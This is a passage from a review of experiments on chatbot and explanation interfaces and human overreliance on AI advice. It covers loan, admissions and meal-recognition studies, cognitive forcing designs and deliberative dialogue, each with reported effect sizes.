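Nor does the small difference between the groups mean that chat and fixed answers are equally good. The difference in average error was 2.86 rentals, and the test statistic was t = 0.46. Since t is the difference divided by its standard error, the standard error is 2.86 / 0.46, or about 6.2. With samples of this size, the 95 per cent interval extends roughly two standard errors either way:

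2.86 ± 2.03 × 6.2 = about −10 to +15

So the assistant might reduce people's error by 10 rentals compared with the page, or increase it by 15. A reduction of 10 would matter because people with the page beat the model by only about 23 rentals.

If the groups were about equal in size, the interval runs from a benefit of 0.46 standard deviations to a harm of 0.75. Researchers usually call 0.5 a moderate effect. An experiment with 21 people per group would detect an effect of that size only about one time in three. Detecting it four times in five would take about 64 people per group.

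Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, because the effect they observed was small. But a sample of 42 gives only a rough estimate, and it could easily show a small effect when the real one is moderate. They present the experiment as preliminary and plan a larger one that will include a group without assistance and vary the plots and the feedback separately.

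### Asking for facts instead of explanations

Some decisions depend mainly on finding the right facts, and a chatbot might help with those even if it doesn't help people judge a model's advice. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries, who used either a dashboard or a GPT-4o chatbot to make decisions from a simulated factory's machine signals, alarms and maintenance records. The study had no prediction model to explain, so it measures access to information and can't show anything about reliance on a model's advice.

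| Average score (% of the maximum) | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest task | 93.3 | 85.7 |
| Middle task | 86.6 | 82.7 |
| Hardest task | 47.0 | 50.2 |
| All three | 75.6 | 73.0 |

The chatbot had a reliable lead over the dashboard only on the easiest task, and that lead shrank reliably between the easiest task and the hardest. The overall difference of 2.6 points could be due to chance. Managers were faster with the chatbot and reported less mental effort, but both advantages shrank as the tasks got harder. They were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's.

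This pattern seems plausible for lending too. A loan officer can quickly find out from a chatbot how many payments an applicant missed, but to compare several applicants, the officer has to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them. However, all participants did the hardest task last, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. Of the 234 people who entered the main study, 100 dropped out or failed the researchers' checks, some of them after the software had assigned them an interface.

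People who rated their own data skills as low scored 12.4 points higher with the chatbot than with the dashboard, while scores for everyone else did not differ reliably between the two. If this result holds, a bank could offer chat to the staff who need it. But the planned comparison between people with low and high self-rated skills was not significant, so Figliè and colleagues don't treat the 12.4-point difference as support for their hypothesis.

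Users in two smaller studies found both chat and dashboard interfaces useful. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), an exploratory study by the same group, 20 people, mostly with a computer science background, tried both. The results suggested that the chatbot saved effort, while the dashboard remained valuable for an overview and for checking answers. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, all three interviewed participants recommended combining chat and dashboard in one tool. They found the chat easier to start with and liked that its answers focused on one patient, while the dashboard let them see the whole model and a single case together. These are opinions from very few people, and neither study shows that a combined tool would improve decisions.

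### Experiments that favour interaction

Talking to a language model can improve people's answers. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered 72 two-option questions alone and then again after a dialogue with a language model. Their estimated accuracy rose from 56 to 69 per cent. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, so people gained about two-thirds of what they would have gained by copying all its answers.

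The dialogue also showed people the model's answer, so this before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the gain came from discussing the answer and how much from just seeing it. The model was GPT-3.5, which is far behind current ones. A better model would probably raise people's accuracy further, but that could be because they copy its answers.

Zhang et al. (2025) cite an earlier experiment as showing that answers to follow-up questions improve collaborative decision-making with AI. This appears to be the experiment with the hidden human expert, whose answers helped people choose the best of three image classifiers. That benefits somebody buying or selecting a model, but judging whether a model the bank already uses is wrong about a particular application is a different skill. Lomo and Singh (2025), in *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance*, plan to test that skill by comparing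 dialogue with static explanations in a deception-detection task. They expect dialogue to help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, but their abstract gives no results.

The most encouraging result comes from an interactive graph rather than a dialogue. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people checked a language model's step-by-step reasoning for mistakes. They identified the exact faulty step 85.2 per cent of the time when they used an interactive graph of the steps, compared with 66.1 per cent when they read the reasoning as ordinary text. They weren't reliably slower or faster with the graph.

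But the mistakes in that task were in the explanation itself, where a careful reader could find them. Loan and bail decisions are different because the right answer depends on what the applicant or defendant does later. A loan officer could check every step of a correct explanation and still approve somebody who then loses her job and stops paying.

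## Why can dialogue raise reliance on wrong advice, and can design prevent it?

In the loan study by He and colleagues, people who could question the model gave up more of their correct first answers than people who saw only its advice. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. They didn't measure the illusion, but they found that people who felt they understood the system better also tended to follow more of its wrong advice.

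Overreliance rose when people selected explanations on a dashboard and rose further with the language-model agent, so conversation can't be the only cause. In Liu and colleagues' study, people who changed the inputs themselves were no better at resisting wrong predictions than people with static explanations. Humanlike wording might explain why overreliance was higher with the agent than with the dashboard, but something else must explain the dashboard's large effect.

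### The illusion of explanatory depth

The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, who named the illusion, found that people rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain how a device or natural phenomenon works. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) summarise this research in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* and list several likely causes. One is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they also know how the parts work together. An attribution chart could easily have this effect, since it lists the inputs but doesn't show how they interact.

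Chromik and colleagues tested for the illusion with SHAP explanations of a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. Their interface showed 16 loan requests at a time and let people load others or enter a made-up applicant. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 online alone. Everyone repeatedly rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

| Average rating after | With a moderator | Online |
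|---|---|---|
| Seeing only the predictions | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's output for new cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing how many predictions were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, people answered fewer than three of the eight test questions correctly, while guessing would have got them almost two. By the end, both groups rated their understanding about a point lower than they had after exploring the explanations.

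This is direct evidence that people overrate what they learn from an explanation interface. But the online group rated its understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanation, so most of the overestimate was already there and the explanations added only 0.42 points. Nobody in the study made a lending decision, so it can't show that the illusion leads people to follow wrong advice. It also can't show that dialogue makes the illusion stronger.

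Asking people to write down how the model worked reliably lowered their ratings only when a moderator was present. Those participants spent 10.9 minutes writing, while online participants spent 6.7 minutes. A bank that asked its officers to explain the model might get the same benefit only if the officers took the exercise seriously.

### Answers that leave nothing to ask

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how a language model's explanations affect reliance. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, along with a reply from a fictional AI system. Half of the replies were wrong. Some replies gave only an answer, while others added an explanation written by GPT-4o, links to sources, or both. People could write a follow-up question but got no response to it.

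| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (%) | 67.2 | 78.2 | 73.4 | 79.9 |
| Wrong answers followed (%) | 78.2 | 82.8 | 68.2 | 76.9 |
| Wrote a follow-up to a right answer (%) | 71.4 | 28.2 | 34.4 | 12.7 |
| Wrote a follow-up to a wrong answer (%) | 65.3 | 27.6 | 47.1 | 25.6 |

(People followed wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong.)

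Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers, and the two increases did not differ reliably. They also cut the share of people who had a follow-up question by more than half, even when the answer was wrong. This is a problem for conversational interfaces because they can correct a mistake only if the user keeps asking, and a user satisfied with the first answer may never ask the question that would expose the error.

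Sources worked better, raising agreement with right answers and lowering agreement with wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the answer they were shown was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't, though the people who checked may have been more careful anyway. The sources were real and mostly accurate. Few loan decisions can be settled by a web page, so the closest equivalent would be a link to the applicant's payment record.

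People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7 per cent of the time) than when it was consistent (83.3 per cent). Only three questions had inconsistent explanations, so some of this difference may come from the questions themselves. If the effect is real, a more capable language model could make overreliance worse by removing the contradictions that now help people spot wrong answers.

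Kim and colleagues suggest that these explanations are persuasive partly because they are fluent, but their study compared explanations with no explanation and did not vary how fluent the text was. Marusich and colleagues did vary the wording in their experiment, and more persuasive explanations did not increase reliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how an agent's warmth affects reliance, cites interviews in which people considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". However, according to *Is That Clear?* (2026), people may rely less on a language model's answer when it expresses uncertainty in the first person.

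### Effort, confirmation and unexamined reasons

People who have spent a long time questioning a system may accept its advice so that the effort doesn't feel wasted. This fits the loan study, where the agent group took the longest and resisted wrong advice least often. But the study did not vary effort separately. In a deliberation experiment described below, people spent about seven times as long on each decision and followed less wrong advice, so time alone doesn't seem to be the cause.

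People may also ask questions whose answers support what they already believe. Kruschel and colleagues cite research by Bauer and colleagues as evidence that explanations can change how people process information and so let misconceptions persist. In the loan example, an officer who expects a refusal may ask what counted against the applicant and get three true reasons, without learning that a clean payment record would have been enough for approval. To test whether such questions cause overreliance, researchers could randomly assign people to ask either what supports the advice or what speaks against it.

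The last possible cause is the explanations themselves. SHAP measures how far an input moved the score, whether or not it should have. If the model penalises people for applying on a paper form, SHAP correctly shows the penalty but doesn't indicate that it is unjustified. An officer who takes an accurate explanation as evidence that the model's reasons are good will follow wrong advice with more confidence. SHAP certainly has this limitation, but it is unclear how much overreliance results from it.

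### Deciding before the advice appears

People can overlook an AI's mistake even when its explanation shows it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked people to look at a photograph of a meal and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested a replacement. In a quarter of the cases, it had failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. People could have spotted the omission by comparing the list with the photograph, but those given this explanation chose the right ingredient to remove in only 8 per cent of those cases. People working without the AI did so in 49 per cent.

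The researchers tried three cognitive forcing functions, designs that interrupt quick judgements and make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve this purpose. One design made people decide before they saw the advice and then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. The experiment had 199 participants, and the table combines the results for the three designs.

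| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all cases (%) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong (%) | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (%) | – | 64 | 48 |

People followed less wrong advice with the forcing designs, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. They must therefore have done worse when the advice was right. If r is the share of right choices in those cases, then

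0.75r + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.56, so r = 0.72

0.75r + 0.25 × 0.27 = 0.57, so r = 0.67

The published averages suggest that a gain of 19 points when the AI was wrong came with a loss of about 5 points when it was right. These figures are approximate because the averages are adjusted. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the loss cancelled out most of the gain.

The three designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment provides no evidence that deciding first works better than a short wait. Deciding first also isn't enough to prevent overreliance. Everyone in He and colleagues' study decided first, and the explanation interfaces still lowered RSR.

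People rated the forcing designs as more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A bank that judged such a design by its officers' satisfaction might therefore drop it even though it was preventing mistakes. The benefit also depended on how much people enjoyed effortful thinking. When Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by this trait, both halves became better at finding the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong, but only those who enjoyed such thinking also became reliably better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

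### Turning the explanation into a question

A system can ask about a reason instead of stating it. In the loan example, it might ask, "If she missed one payment while in hospital, does it follow that she will miss others?" The officer then has to work out the answer herself.

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Those who received questions were better at recognising flawed statements than those who received ordinary explanations or no feedback. MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, reports that questions also made people want to check other sources.

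But the AI in this experiment was always correct, so its questions pointed towards the right answer. The result shows that questions can convey good advice better than statements, but not whether they help people resist bad advice. A question based on a wrong prediction could lead somebody to doubt a sound argument, and might be more persuasive than a statement because the conclusion would feel like their own. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a design guide that includes the technique, warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and should be tested with a system's actual users.

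People who can spot bad logic can still be misled by false facts. Danry et al. (2025) recommend teaching people to recognise logically invalid arguments as a defence against AI-driven misinformation. That would help the officer with a bad inference about the hospital stay, but not if the bank had lost the payment, because the refusal would then follow logically from a false record.

A conversational interface could also suggest questions that probe the model's weaknesses. *Questions* (2025) proposes a taxonomy for building a "reflection machine", which asks decision-makers questions inspired by Socratic dialogue. For the loan, useful questions would include "Which single input decided this case?", "What does the record leave out?" and "How often has the model been wrong about people like her?" The taxonomy helps designers write such questions, but it is not evidence that the questions improve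 people's decisions.

The purpose of a question matters too. *Is That Clear?* distinguishes questions that prompt people to reason from clarifying questions, which a system asks to find out what the user wants before it answers. Asking the officer whether she wants the reasons for a refusal or ways to overturn it may produce a more relevant reply, but it doesn't make her examine the advice. The evaluative dialogue in He and colleagues' study came closer to doing that, but it showed people how the model used the inputs they chose and not where the model might be wrong.

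### Arguing about points of disagreement

The most promising results come from dialogue about specific disagreements. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma et al., 2024) describes a system that helps people decide which applicants to admit to a graduate programme. People first enter how much they think each part of an application should raise or lower the chance of admission. The system then shows the model's SHAP values on the same scale, highlights large differences and prompts people to discuss them. GPT-3.5 writes the replies using evidence from the model and its training data, such as how an applicant's grades compare with everyone else's.

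The system can also revise its opinion about an input:

new opinion = [(1 − U) · system's opinion + S · person's opinion] / (1 − U + S)

U is the model's uncertainty and S is the strength of the person's argument, both between 0 and 1. Suppose the system lowers the applicant's chance of approval by 20 points for the missed payment, and the officer thinks it should make no difference. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.6, the two figures get equal weight and the system's figure moves from −20 to −10.

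The language model sets S by rating the argument for clarity, evidence, logic and six other qualities, but it can't check whether the argument is true. A well-written false excuse could therefore change the system's opinion more than a poorly written true account. Of the 48 people who used the system, 13 were unsure how or why it had changed its opinion, and 11 thought it changed too much.

Ma and colleagues compared these 48 people with 51 who received advice and SHAP explanations without discussion. Another 54 worked alone. Each person judged four applications, and both groups that received advice made a prediction before seeing it. The researchers chose difficult cases on which the model was right only about half the time.

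| | SHAP explanation | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (%) | 71 | 68 |
| Wrong advice followed (%) | 65 | 47 |
| Decisions right (%) | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Median time per decision (seconds) | 33 | 236 |
| Trust in the system, out of 7 | 5.52 | 4.47 |

The gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice grew from 6 points to 21, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just less reliant on advice overall. The model favoured applicants from the United States over those from Asia, and 15 of the 48 participants questioned biases of this kind during their conversations.

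The loss on right advice was 3 points, which was not statistically significant, and the results are consistent with anything from a gain of about 9 points to a loss of about 14. A loss on right advice matters because most models in use are right more than half of the time. Ma and colleagues' model was right on about 80 per cent of the test data from which they picked the difficult cases. If people followed right and wrong advice across that data at the same rates as in the study, they would make 65 per cent of decisions correctly with deliberation and 64 per cent with the ordinary explanation, so nearly all of the benefit would disappear. People might, however, behave differently with easier cases.

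The experiment also does not show that the discussion itself helped. The deliberation group also had to judge every part of the application beforehand, and its system could move towards the user's view. Either could have made people more willing to keep their own answers. A third group that entered detailed opinions but had no discussion would help separate these effects.

Taking seven times as long per decision would be hard to justify for routine loans. People who deliberated were also less satisfied than those who worked alone, although 43 of the 48 said the discussion had helped them make more informed decisions. A bank could limit the extra time by using deliberation only when the officer and the model disagree and the score is close to the threshold. Current language models would probably interpret objections better than GPT-3.5 did, but they might also produce more convincing arguments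 for wrong predictions.

### The same refusal explained in two ways

Suppose the officer is inclined to approve the applicant with a score of −0.6 and asks why the model advises refusal. A fluent system might reply, "Her missed payment, below-average income and higher debt all point the same way. Together they suggest an elevated risk, so refusal is the prudent choice." The reply gives the inputs and their directions correctly, so a check for narration errors would find no errors in them. But the calculation doesn't show that refusal is prudent. The reply also gives the officer no reason to ask anything else, so she decides to refuse the applicant instead.

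A deliberative system would begin by asking how much weight she gives each input. She answers that she would ignore the missed payment because the applicant was in hospital at the time. The system replies that this payment decides the case, since a clean record would raise the score to 0.2, and that the model has no information about why she missed it. It adds that officers have approved 60 earlier applicants with one missed payment and a similar score, of whom 39 repaid. Finally, it asks whether anything in the file confirms the hospital stay. (The repayment figures are invented.)

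A counterfactual explanation can supply the score of 0.2, but the rest of the reply depends on what the officer thinks, what the data leave out, which past borrowers count as similar and whether they repaid. Explanation methods alone don't provide this information. SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals need only the model and its inputs, so they would give the same explanation for this applicant whether all 60 past borrowers had repaid or none had.

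The repayment record also needs careful wording. Converted to a probability, the model's score of −0.6 means a 35 per cent chance of repayment, but 65 per cent of the similar borrowers repaid. The model might be too harsh, or officers might have approved only the applicants they had good reason to trust. With 60 cases, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Restricting the comparison to people who had missed a payment while in hospital would make it more relevant but might leave only three or four cases.

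The system also has to report the record when the record supports the model's advice. If only 15 of the 60 had repaid, the system should tell the officer that just as clearly. If it always looked for a weak point, she would learn to doubt right advice as well as wrong advice.

None of the experiments above tested replies that included the model's record on similar cases, and the evidence on simpler warnings is discouraging. Buçinca and colleagues tested a version of their explanation that showed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain, and people did no better with it than with the plain explanation.

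*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the 2026 experiment on written explanations, also tested whether people use signs of disagreement within an AI system. Its 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice based on photographs and technical specifications. Some could see whether the two assessments agreed. The advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not they did, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. People still followed the advice more often when they saw the assessments agree, but seeing them disagree did not change their decisions. This shows that extra detail can persuade people when it shouldn't. The experiment doesn't show that they would miss a genuine warning, because ignoring the disagreement was reasonable here.

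The researchers suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability, and explaining the conflict. In the loan dialogue, the system would need to report how often officers had been right when they disagreed with the model about a missed payment.
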